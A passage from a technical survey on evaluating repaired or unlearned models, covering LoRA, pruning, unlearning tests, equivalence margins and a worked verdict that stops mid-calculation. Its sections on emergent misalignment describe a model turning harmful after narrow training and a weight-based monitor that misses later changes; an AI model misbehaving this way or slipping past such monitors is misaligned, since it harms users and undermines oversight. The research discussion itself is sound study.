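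Their method identifies the heads that affect an answer. It takes two chemistry prompts that differ in one respect, such as the molecule, and runs the model on one of them while mixing in activations from the other. For each head, a mask value m sets the mixture:

(1 − m) × activation from the original prompt + m × activation from the changed prompt.

An optimiser adjusts the masks to make the answer to the changed prompt more likely, with a penalty that keeps most masks small. The heads with masks near 1 form the "circuit". Rojas Nunez and colleagues repeat the search on the starting, SFT and RL models and compare the results. They call a head vulnerable if its mask is lower after SFT than after RL by more than a chosen margin.

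The starting model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the heads in the original circuit, while the RL model's had about 296 and included 68%. Because each circuit covers about half the model's heads, randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes would include 46% and 51% of the original circuit on average. SFT's overlap is only slightly above chance, while RL's is clearly above it. The paper doesn't report how closely two searches on the same model agree, which would help in interpreting these overlaps.

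The definition of vulnerability also counts only heads that are weaker after SFT than after RL. Some heads could be weaker after RL, and a fair count would include both. More importantly, Rojas Nunez and colleagues found the circuits using chemistry questions, the task they were training on, but measured forgetting on other benchmarks. Keeping the chemistry heads may correlate with keeping common sense or programming ability, but the experiment doesn't show that keeping those heads preserves these abilities.

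The result is compatible with *RL's Razor*, for two reasons. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. The RL training also started from the original model in *RL's Razor*, but from the SFT model in the circuit study. If RL stays close to its starting point, then in the circuit study it would stay close to the SFT model, which had already moved away from the original.

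A larger divergence on old tasks can also be harmless, for instance if the model becomes more confident in answers that were already right. The circuit study therefore gives a reason not to use KL divergence alone as a measure of forgetting. But it covers only one model and doesn't report the divergences or benchmark scores behind its claim, so it is weak evidence that circuits predict forgetting better.

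### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Two fine-tuned models can score almost the same on the new task even though their weights changed in very different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, studied this in RoBERTa, an early language model, and in LLaMA2-7B. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa scored 87.5% after full fine-tuning and between 86.8% and 87.4% with LoRA at six different ranks.

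"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" compared the singular directions of each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions. LoRA often added a strong direction, called an intruder dimension, that resembled none of the old ones. Formally, an intruder dimension is a singular direction of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every original singular direction is below a chosen threshold. In two dimensions, at least one of these similarities must be 0.71 or more, but in 1,000 dimensions all of them can be as low as 0.03.

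LoRA models with more intruder dimensions tended to forget more. For RoBERTa, the rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting, measured as loss on text like its original training data, was 0.97 across different learning rates and training lengths. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruder dimensions had no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task, so checking that accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

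Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest intruder dimension in each matrix to see whether it caused the forgetting. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank 256, shrinking these dimensions to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. At rank 16, the same reduction removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting, though a tester has to choose how far to shrink them.

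They suggest using the number of intruder dimensions to choose between models that do equally well on the new task, since counting them requires no test data. That seems reasonable for comparing two LoRA models, but it could be misleading for models trained with different methods. After training on a single task, fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruder dimensions but still usually forgot more than LoRA models.

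The order reversed when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in turn, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA lost its earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. The output layer was retrained for each task before testing, so the damage was in the representations and not just in an outdated output layer. Anyone who makes several LoRA repairs to one model should therefore retest the earlier repairs or keep the adapters separate.

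### Pruning and the interpolation barrier

Pruning always changes a model's weights, but its effect on activations and answers can vary. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) removed the smallest weights from copies of image models, without retraining, and compared the copies with the originals. They measured accuracy, CKA with the original, and the interpolation barrier between the two sets of weights.

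As more weights were pruned, the barrier rose before CKA fell. In the vision transformers, removing 40% of the weights produced an accuracy barrier of more than 40 percentage points, while CKA stayed above 0.7. Sirikova and Chan conclude that a model's function is more fragile than its representations.

However, the barrier is a poor measure of function. It describes how accuracy changes along one path through weight space, and most points on that path are mixtures of the two models that nobody intends to use. In this case, the surviving weights stay fixed along the path while the others shrink steadily to zero.

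The size of the barrier also depends on the baseline. Suppose the original model scores 75%, the pruned one 30% and the halfway mixture 70%. The largest drop from the original's accuracy is 45 points, which is just the accuracy lost at the pruned end. If the baseline is instead a straight line between the two models' scores, it is at 52.5% halfway. The mixture scores above that, so there is no barrier at that point. Sirikova and Chan describe the barrier as an accuracy drop along the path but don't make the baseline clear. They also treat a zero barrier as proof that two models are functionally equivalent, which doesn't follow under the straight-line definition.

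The barrier results are also less credible because the paper describes interpolating between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. These two image models have different numbers of layers, so there is no straight line between their weights.

The ordinary accuracy scores are better evidence for the paper's conclusion. They also fell more steeply than CKA, especially in the vision transformers, but a CKA of 0.7 and a 40-point loss in accuracy are on different scales.

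Language models can also lose accuracy while their representations stay similar to the original's. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed half of a model's layers, and accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell to chance. The remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the original.

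### Retraining after pruning

A pruned model can recover its answers without recovering its old representations. In an early example, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

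In DistilBERT, the F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915, and eight brought it to 0.928. But the neurons that responded to place names were now distributed differently across the layers. The last layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. Some neurons that began responding to place names also kept some of their earlier responses. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well.

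Removing the neurons that respond most to places may itself cause some of this shift, because it leaves fewer candidates in the layers that held most of them. The DistilGPT2 results are less convincing. Removing the chosen neurons lowered the model's F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing random ones lowered it to 0.219, so the method probably missed the neurons that mattered most. Still, the DistilBERT result shows that a model can regain a skill quickly while the neurons that support it change.

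More recent work directly compares the repaired model's representations with the original's. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired models after pruning, quantization or fine-tuning by training them to match the original's output probabilities. After quantization, larger gains in accuracy tended to go with larger increases in CKA at the last hidden layer. Adding a penalty on increases in CKA reduced the recovery. After pruning, however, accuracy sometimes recovered while CKA stayed level or fell.

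This suggests that the type of damage matters. Quantization leaves a slightly inaccurate version of every weight, so returning to the old representation may be the easiest repair. A pruned model has lost some of the parts that produced that representation and may need a different solution. The paper is still rough, though, and its results need an independent check. Its abstract says that CKA rises with recovery from forgetting, but a later section says that it doesn't, and a heading still contains a request for confirmation.

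A model's outputs immediately after pruning can also be a poor guide to how well a repair will work. In *Small LLMs* (2026), removing half of one model's weights raised its perplexity on web text to 24,686, so it was barely functioning as a language model. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it performed about as well as models pruned to the same size by other methods, including those that pruning had damaged much less.

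## Models trained to forget or to stop misbehaving

Some repairs are meant to remove something from a model, such as private data, dangerous knowledge or a bad habit from fine-tuning. The original model still contains it, so if the repaired model stays very close to the original on related inputs, the repair may have failed. Greater distance isn't necessarily better, though, because a ruined model is also far from the original.

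### The retrained reference

Researchers call the data they want to remove the forget set and the remaining training data the retain set. The usual reference is a model retrained on the retain set alone. It shows how much the original model should change, which is often less than people expect. A classifier that never saw a beagle would never answer "beagle", but it would still have learned about fur and ears from pictures of other dogs, so its representation of a beagle would resemble the original model's. Similarly, a language model that never read a particular article can still guess many of its words.

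Retraining is slow even for image models. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) needed about 78 hours to retrain ResNet-50, an image classifier, without 100 of its 1,000 classes, while one of the unlearning methods they tested took 30 minutes. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), reports that retraining a large language model takes too many resources to be practical, so most studies rely on indirect evidence. Each new removal request also requires a new reference. Deciding which data to leave out is hard when many documents teach the same skill, and Xu and colleagues had no well-defined retain set in their experiments on mathematical reasoning.

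### Forgotten classes in an image model

Kim and colleagues used ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs, and chose the 100 forgotten classes at random. They compared the models produced by several unlearning methods with both the original and the retrained model. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten image the most likely label among the kept classes. DUCK moves each forgotten image's activations towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forgotten images.

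They also tested the representations on other datasets, including one of 200 bird species. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled each bird photograph using the five labelled photographs with the most similar activations. This test doesn't use the model's output layer.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes | Accuracy, kept classes | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, birds | CKA with retrained model, birds |
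|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | 43.4% | 0.82 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 75.6% | 36.9% | 1.00 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 76.9% | 43.3% | 0.85 |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.5% | 39.0% | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 0.10 |

The model trained with pseudo-labelling almost matches the retrained model when judged by its outputs. But its activations are as useful for recognising birds as the original model's, while the retrained model's are clearly less useful. This is good evidence that pseudo-labelling left most of the network unchanged. Kim and colleagues also found that training only the last layer, which leaves every earlier layer unchanged, gave similar output scores.

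The CKA scores are harder to interpret. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, already scores 0.82, so pseudo-labelling's 0.85 is only a small improvement. On ImageNet, every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained model. By itself, this is weak evidence that the methods failed, though Kim and colleagues treat it as a sign that they did. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights and inherits many features that depend on the original's random seed and have nothing to do with the forgotten classes. Retraining a second model with a different seed would show how much similarity to expect between models that differ only in seed.

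Choosing the forgotten classes at random also makes the test too easy, because the kept classes may include very similar ones. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a harder version, in which the model had to forget the classes most similar to those in the other dataset. As they raised the number of forgotten classes from 100 to 300, the output scores of pseudo-labelling and DUCK stayed high, but their representation scores fell.

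A membership inference attack, a common privacy test that predicts whether an example was in the training data, also failed to distinguish a model with hidden knowledge from a broken one. It classed 99% of the forgotten images as unseen after pseudo-labelling and 98% after gradient ascent, although gradient ascent had destroyed most of the model's other abilities.

### How far the representation should move

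*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) addresses the concern that unlearning methods change the representation too little. The method attaches extra modules to three intermediate stages of the network and trains the activations for forgotten images to resemble those for kept images, both at these stages and at the last one, while preserving accuracy on the kept classes.

They measured CKA with the original model on test images of the forgotten classes. They also used the Information Difference Index, which estimates how much the activations still reveal about the forgotten labels. It is 1 for the original model and 0 for the retrained one. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 with 100 forgotten ImageNet classes:

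| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes | CKA with original | Remaining information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.4% | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| COLA | 0.0% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.0% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Erase at the Core | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.05 |

COLA's CKA with the original model is nearly the same as the retrained model's, yet COLA keeps most of the information about the forgotten classes. SCRUB's representation has moved much further from the original than the retrained model's and still keeps 70% of the information on this scale. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, training on random labels lowered CKA to 0.45 but left 93% of the information. So a CKA that matches the retrained model's, or is much lower, doesn't show that the information is gone.

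Erase at the Core removes nearly all the information by this measure, but its test accuracy on the kept classes is about four percentage points lower than the retrained model's. Its CKA of 0.39 is also far below the retrained model's 0.86, so it has changed the representation in ways that forgetting these classes didn't require.

Lee and colleagues count lower CKA as better in their overall score, a harmonic mean of nine measures. By the same formula, the retrained model would score 57.3, while Erase at the Core scores 85.8. Four of the ten unlearning methods would score higher than the retrained model they are meant to match. One of them is SalUn, whose test accuracy on the kept classes is only 36%. An unlearning score should instead reward a CKA close to the retrained model's.

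### Relearning tests in language models

A tester without a retrained reference can still run a relearning test. Xu and colleagues trained Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to forget arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, and Qwen2.5-7B to forget mathematics problems. They mainly used six methods based on gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (a related method that penalises the unwanted text) or random labels. They then briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model and measured its accuracy again.

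A single request to forget had shallow effects. Gradient ascent with a penalty on changes to other outputs lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One relearning pass through the forget set restored accuracy to about 77%. Xu and colleagues also plotted activations from single-request models unlearned by plain gradient ascent, and the CKA between these activations and the original model's stayed close to 1 at every layer.

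They then made 100 requests in a row. To summarise the change in the representation, they took the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most at each layer, measured how far the activations had shifted in that plane, and averaged the distance over layers. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, with relearning on all the forgotten data.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned | PCA distance, unlearned | Forget-set accuracy, relearned | PCA distance, relearned |
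|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

Before any relearning, the PCA distance separated the one model that didn't later recover from the two that did, whereas accuracy alone would suggest that all three had forgotten most of the data. The other measures were mostly consistent with this. When knowledge returned quickly, CKA went back to nearly 1 and the distribution of Fisher information to roughly its original shape. When it didn't return, CKA stayed low and the Fisher values shifted permanently towards zero.

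However, the model that failed to recover was broken. Its accuracy on the retain set had also fallen to zero, and relearning raised it only to 1.8%. In this experiment, a large change in the representation predicted lasting damage rather than successful removal. The PCA distance also has no natural scale and ignores every direction outside the chosen plane, so it could miss a small but important feature.

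The relearning test also needs a control, because training on the forget set can teach a model the data from scratch. Some relearned models scored 83.8% on the forget set, nearly five points above the original model, so at least part of their accuracy was probably new learning. The best control would be a model never trained on the data, which is then given the same relearning training for the same number of steps. If the unlearned model learns faster than the control, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. Recovery after training on unrelated text is also some evidence of this, because such text can't teach the missing facts directly. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy recovered more slowly with retained or unrelated data than with the forget set.

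Failure to relearn doesn't prove deletion either, because the relearning run can itself damage the model. One model was trained to raise the loss on forgotten text and lower it on retained text. After six requests at the highest learning rate, it still scored 77.0% on the forget set, and relearning reduced that to 61.6%.

Xu and colleagues found a case that looked more like real removal. They used WAGLE, which updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set, and then had the model relearn from half as much retained data as they had unlearned. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9%, while retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. The PCA distance after unlearning was 11.8, close to the 11.5 in the table above, where accuracy recovered fully. The difference in recovery may come from the relearning data as much as from the method, since a tenth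 of the forget set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. A PCA distance therefore can't predict recovery unless the tester also specifies the relearning data and how long the model will train on it.

### Refusals without much change in the representation

Unlearning can also change a model's answers while leaving its representations almost untouched. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) took three models that accept both text and images and trained each on 1,500 harmful text requests, raising the loss on harmful answers and lowering it on refusals. A KL penalty kept each model's answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's. They then tested whether the models also refused harmful requests that arrived as images.

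In LLaVA-1.5, the success rate of these image requests fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA with the original model on harmful images was still 0.95. Balaji and colleagues suggest that the model learned a new boundary, near its output, between answering and refusing, and that this boundary applied to images without much change in how the model represented them. This is plausible because a refusal may depend on a small feature that contributes little to CKA. Their six comparisons covered three models and two directions of transfer, and in the other five, lower CKA went with stronger transfer.

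LLaVA's high CKA is not clear evidence that the removal was shallow. When the researchers used a more varied set of images, a safety classifier judged 16% of LLaVA's responses unsafe, compared with 19% of InstructBLIP's and 39% of IDEFICS's, even though InstructBLIP's representations had changed earliest and most. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, but these results don't support the idea that a larger drop in CKA makes removal more durable.

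### Weight displacement and paths between models

The size and location of the weight change did not explain transfer any better. Balaji and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, unlearning from images and testing on text. In each model, both kinds of unlearning changed the weights most in similar layers, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71. Yet unlearning from text transferred well to images in all three models, while after unlearning from images, LLaVA still failed to refuse 40% of harmful text requests.

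Even within one model, forgetting doesn't increase steadily with distance from the original weights. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. The mixtures behaved like the original model for much of the way between the two, and strong forgetting appeared only after the weights passed a threshold. On MUSE, a benchmark based on books and news, the models first stopped reproducing passages word for word and only later lost the knowledge in them. Someone who checks only for copied text could therefore stop the repair too early.

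Cheng and Amiri also looked for mode connectivity, meaning a path between two models' weights along which performance stays good. For unlearning, this means the loss stays low on the retain set and high on the forget set. Many pairs of unlearned models had such a path, but this doesn't show that either model is a good repair. As they moved to larger models and larger forget sets, the largest barrier on the forget measures fell from 18.1 to zero, while the quality of unlearning got worse.

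Models along a smooth path can also differ in ways that matter. On MUSE's news data, one set of models along a path had similar scores for copied text, forgotten knowledge and retained knowledge, but their privacy scores, which should be close to zero, ranged from −100 to +100. The tester would have to measure privacy on the model being released, since good scores for models nearby in weight space don't guarantee a good privacy score for that model.

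Cheng and Amiri also compared unlearned models with retrained ones on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. A retrained reference is easier to produce for this benchmark because the original training data can't have included invented authors. For most unlearning methods, there were barriers on the straight path between the unlearned and retrained models, even when both models performed similarly on retained knowledge. Only negative preference optimization had a smooth path on the forgetting measures. Cheng and Amiri interpret this as evidence that most unlearned models work differently internally from retrained ones. That may well be true, but a barrier describes how mixtures of the two models perform, and doesn't show that the unlearned model still contains the forgotten data.

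### Reversing misbehaviour

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a language model misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give reckless financial advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Earlier studies reported that a little training on good examples reverses the effect, which would make it unusually easy to repair.

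Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how durable the reversal is. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, using 6,000 questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. At regular checkpoints, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

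The repaired model's apparent immunity to risky advice depended on a superficial difference in the training data, where the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples and stayed low even when training returned to risky advice. But after the researchers shortened the safe answers to a similar length, risky advice could misalign the repaired model again.

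The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that rapid realignment itself largely disappeared once length was controlled. The detailed results support the narrower finding about immunity more clearly, and the caption for the length-matched experiment still describes realignment soon after the change. Either way, anyone who repairs misbehaviour with new training data should match the length and style of the good and bad examples. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the model has responded to the advice or to its format.

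StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, showed no strong sign of misalignment, because the fault mainly affected answers to harmless questions. Someone using only that benchmark could have concluded that the model needed no repair.

Rao and colleagues also tested a supposed internal sign of misalignment, which they call representational drift but measured on the LoRA weights, not on activations. At each training step, they compared the direction the weights had recently moved in with the direction they moved in next. Earlier work had found a sudden turn when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw this turn as a spike around step 200 in the first round of risky training, but saw no such spike when the model switched to safe advice or back again. A monitor based on this turn would have missed the later changes in behaviour.

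### Reactions to further training

A claim that a fault won't return is partly a prediction of how the model will react to more training. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) asks whether measurements of a model's current state can identify another model that will react in the same way. "Response" in the title means the effect of a disturbance on later training, not the model's answers to questions.

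The experiment used a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Truong took checkpoints from separate training runs and tripled the weight decay, which penalizes large weights, for 200 steps. A second copy of each checkpoint trained on the same batches with the weight decay unchanged. Truong measured the response as the difference in log test loss between the two copies 500 steps after the checkpoint.

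This response was a stable property of a checkpoint. When Truong repeated the test with different batches, the reliability was 0.934, where 1 means repeated tests of the same checkpoint agree perfectly. Within a training run, 15 measurements of the weights, activations, outputs and gradients helped predict the response, even after allowing for the loss and the overall size of the weights.

The same measurements were much less useful for matching checkpoints from different runs. They seemed to improve the matches by 16.1% compared with using only loss and weight size. Truong then kept the information the measurements shared with loss and weight size, and shuffled the rest between runs. The improvement was at least as large in 30% of these shuffled versions, so it is no evidence that the extra measurements helped.

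The study covers one tiny model, one task and one kind of disturbance, and its checkpoints came from ordinary training, not repairs. A repaired model that shares most of its weights with its reference might be easier to match. Still, the study gives a reason not to infer from similar weights or activations that two models will relearn at the same rate. An experiment based on Truong's design could test this directly by training the repaired model and the reference on the same batches, then repeating with other batches to see how much of the difference is noise.

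## Choosing the measures and reaching a verdict

Two people can measure the same repaired model and reach opposite verdicts because they are testing different claims. It helps to settle the claim, and what would count against it, before measuring anything. A sensible order is:

1. State the claim. "The repair worked" is too vague to test. "The model's arithmetic is within two points of its accuracy before fine-tuning" can turn out to be false.
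2. Fix the reference. A repair that should leave other behaviour as it was in the damaged model needs a second one.
3. Choose a measure that could refute the claim. The LoRA repair of SmolLM2 did well on adjectives, and only measurements on other text exposed its side effects.
4. Measure ordinary variation, the distance between models that count as equally good.
5. Set the margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, before looking at the results.
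6. Test on inputs that nobody used to design, tune or select the repair.
7. Report every distance separately.

The tester should set the scoring rules when setting the margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, and the model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Measures for each claim

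| Claim | Measure that could refute it | What a pass leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are back to what they were | Weight distance from the checkpoint before damage | Nothing about the function if the distance is zero; the outputs if it is only small |
| The behaviour that went wrong is right again | Accuracy on new questions of the faulty kind, counting flips in both directions | Other abilities, and unusual wordings |
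| Nothing else changed | KL divergence and flips on a preservation set, including the largest divergences | Inputs unlike those in the set, such as rare triggers |
| The fault will not return | A relearning test with a control model | Other training data, and longer training |

Representation similarity isn't in the table because it can't settle any of the four claims. It is more useful for finding out where a repair went wrong. It also matters for narrower claims, for example that an unlearned model's activations resemble those of a retrained one.

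### Estimating ordinary variation

Rerunning the reference is the simplest way to start. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of the answers flipped. Changing the software engine, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped between 2.4% and 2.8% of the answers, but changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. A repaired model with 2% flips may therefore differ from its reference no more than two runs of the reference on different software or hardware differ from each other.

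Reruns capture only part of ordinary variation. If the reference is a retrained model, the tester should train several with different seeds, measure the distance between every pair, and check whether the repaired model's distances from them fall in the same range. Borrowing a range from someone else's models is risky. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that CKA between models trained on the same task with different seeds can vary considerably, and that models are more similar across seeds when they learn several tasks together.

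A handful of references gives only a rough range. With four references, if the repaired model is just another equally good model, it still has a one in five chance of being the most unusual of the five, so being the outlier is weak evidence of failure. Reducing that chance to 5% would take nineteen references.

Repeating the repair with different seeds shows whether the method is reliable, which is separate from whether one repaired checkpoint is good enough to use. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) separates the variation in a test score into differences between training runs and chance in which items the test includes, and adding test items reduces only the second.

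Suppose repairs that differ only in seed have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a 1,000-question test adds a sampling error of 1.2 points. A single score then has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.2²) = 1.9 points. Using ten times as many questions lowers this only to 1.5. Averaging the scores of four repairs, each tested on its own 1,000 questions, lowers it to 1.0.

Two or three runs are rarely enough to show that two methods are equivalent. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two runs each, scored by AUROC, a measure of detection on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The methods' averages were within 0.006 of each other, but the runs varied so much that a test for equivalence within 0.01 had only about a 3% chance of succeeding. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 12 runs per method, even if the methods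 were exactly equal.

Testers often have only one reference checkpoint and no budget for another. They can still rerun it to measure the noise in its outputs, and can apply the repair procedure to an undamaged copy. Any distance this sham repair produces comes from the procedure itself. Training undamaged copies briefly on ordinary data, with several seeds, gives a similar baseline. These measurements don't show how much independently trained models would vary, so the tester can claim that the repaired model is close to the reference checkpoint, but not that it is indistinguishable from a freshly trained model.

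### A CKA of 0.95 and a weight distance of 10

A CKA of 0.95 sounds high, but the unrelated random tables described earlier score about the same with 1,000 neurons and 50 inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling the rows of one model's table, so that each input's activations are paired with those of a random other input. The tester recalculates the score after each of, say, 200 shuffles and takes a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

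(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. With 50 inputs, τ is about 0.95 and the calibrated score is close to zero. With 10,000 inputs, τ is about 0.09 and the score barely changes.

The correction also matters for real networks. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45.

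More layers give more chances of a high score, so anyone who searches for the best-matching pair of layers has to repeat the whole search after every shuffle. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns that the resulting threshold may be set by whichever layers have the highest chance level, which could hide a real trend. A repaired model usually has the same layers as its reference, so it is simpler to compare matching layers with debiased CKA, which has a chance level of zero.

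Ordinary variation is a better baseline than shuffling, which tests only whether two representations are related at all. A repaired copy is almost certain to pass that test. If retrained references have a CKA of 0.90 with one another, a repaired model at 0.95 is closer to its reference than they usually are to each other. But if sham repairs score 0.999, then 0.95 means the layer has changed more than the procedure alone would explain.

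It is better to report agreement and its estimated ceiling separately than to divide one by the other. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) trained models to represent neural data from different subjects more similarly. Agreement between subjects fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the gap between agreement and its estimated ceiling narrowed by 0.057 because the ceiling fell by 0.074. A falling ceiling can also improve the ratio of agreement to ceiling.

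A weight distance of 10 is hard to interpret on its own. In a model with 100 million weights, each typically 0.02 in size, it is 5% of the weights' norm, but in a single matrix of a million such weights it is 50%. Even the percentage needs a comparison, such as how far a sham repair moves the weights.

Accuracy also limits how often two models' outputs can disagree. Two models with 98% accuracy can disagree on at most 4% of inputs, but 4% would be low for two models with 60% accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues describe a correction for this, which divides disagreement by one model's error rate.

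### Setting the margin

Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equivalent. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, the difference may be real but hard to detect with the available data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends specifying the smallest difference that would matter (the margin) and testing whether the data rule out differences that large. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), establishes equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

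A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.3 70B with some of its intermediate results stored in 8 bits. Accuracy on about 20,000 questions fell by 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14, and the loss was significant in their pooled test. But the 90% interval for the loss is about 0.06 to 0.52 points, well inside a margin of one point.

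The margin should depend on what the model is for. A two-point loss may not matter on film trivia but probably does on drug doses. Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes it easy to get the preferred answer. For example, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found five of ten pairs of language models equivalent within 0.02 in loss, and all ten within 0.03. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins calculated from the data as "exclusion bounds". These bounds show how large an effect the data rule out, but not that a smaller effect is harmless.

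Few published claims would pass this test. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with the models' answers to individual questions, which a reader would need to check the claim.

### When the distances disagree

| Disagreement | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights far, outputs close | The repair rescaled neurons or changed weights that hardly affect the outputs | The repair hides the fault only on inputs like the test questions | Try reworded and unrelated inputs, then a relearning test |
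| Weights close, outputs far | The changed answers were near-ties, or were the ones that needed fixing | The remaining difference affects sensitive weights | Compare the flips with a rerun, then put back the reference's matrices one at a time |
| Representations close, outputs far | The repair deliberately changed the output layer | The layer has lost a small feature that the output needs, or later layers use it wrongly | Feed the repaired activations into the reference's later layers |
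| Outputs close, representations far | Later layers undo a rotation or rescaling | The models agree only on easy inputs, or the repaired model still holds information it should have lost | Try harder inputs, and train classifiers on the activations |

When the repaired model's weights are far from the reference's but its outputs are close, good results on reworded and unrelated inputs make it more likely that the difference in weights is harmless. If the repaired model relearns the fault faster than a control, that suggests the fault is still there.

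When the reference is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, you can copy its matrices back into the repaired model. If restoring one matrix recovers the outputs, that matrix probably contains the problem. If recovery requires restoring many, the problem is likely to be spread across the model. A few flipped outputs need no further explanation if they also flip when the reference is rerun.

Feeding the repaired model's activations into the reference's later layers shows where the error arises. If the answers are now right, the error comes from the repaired model's own later layers. If they are still wrong, the activations have changed in a way that affects the answers, even if CKA is high, and the next step is the refitting test described earlier.

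When a repaired model's outputs are close to the reference's but its representations are far from them, it is worth checking how the representations changed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that if a model's activations have only rotated, CKA stays near 1 however low the cosine similarity drops. A low CKA means the relationships between inputs have changed. As the earlier rescaling examples showed, that is not always harmful, so the tester still needs to test the model on the harder inputs.

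### A worked verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer deliberately damages a model to test a repair method, and keeps the original checkpoint as the reference. On 1,000 new questions of the kind the damage affected, the reference gets 820 right, the damaged model 400 and the repaired model 810. The repaired model misses 30 questions that the reference got right, and gets 20 right that the reference missed.

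The net loss is 1.0 percentage point. Using Kübler and colleagues' formula for the variance of a paired difference, its standard error is

√((0.05 − 0.01²) / 1000) = 0.0071, or 0.71 points,

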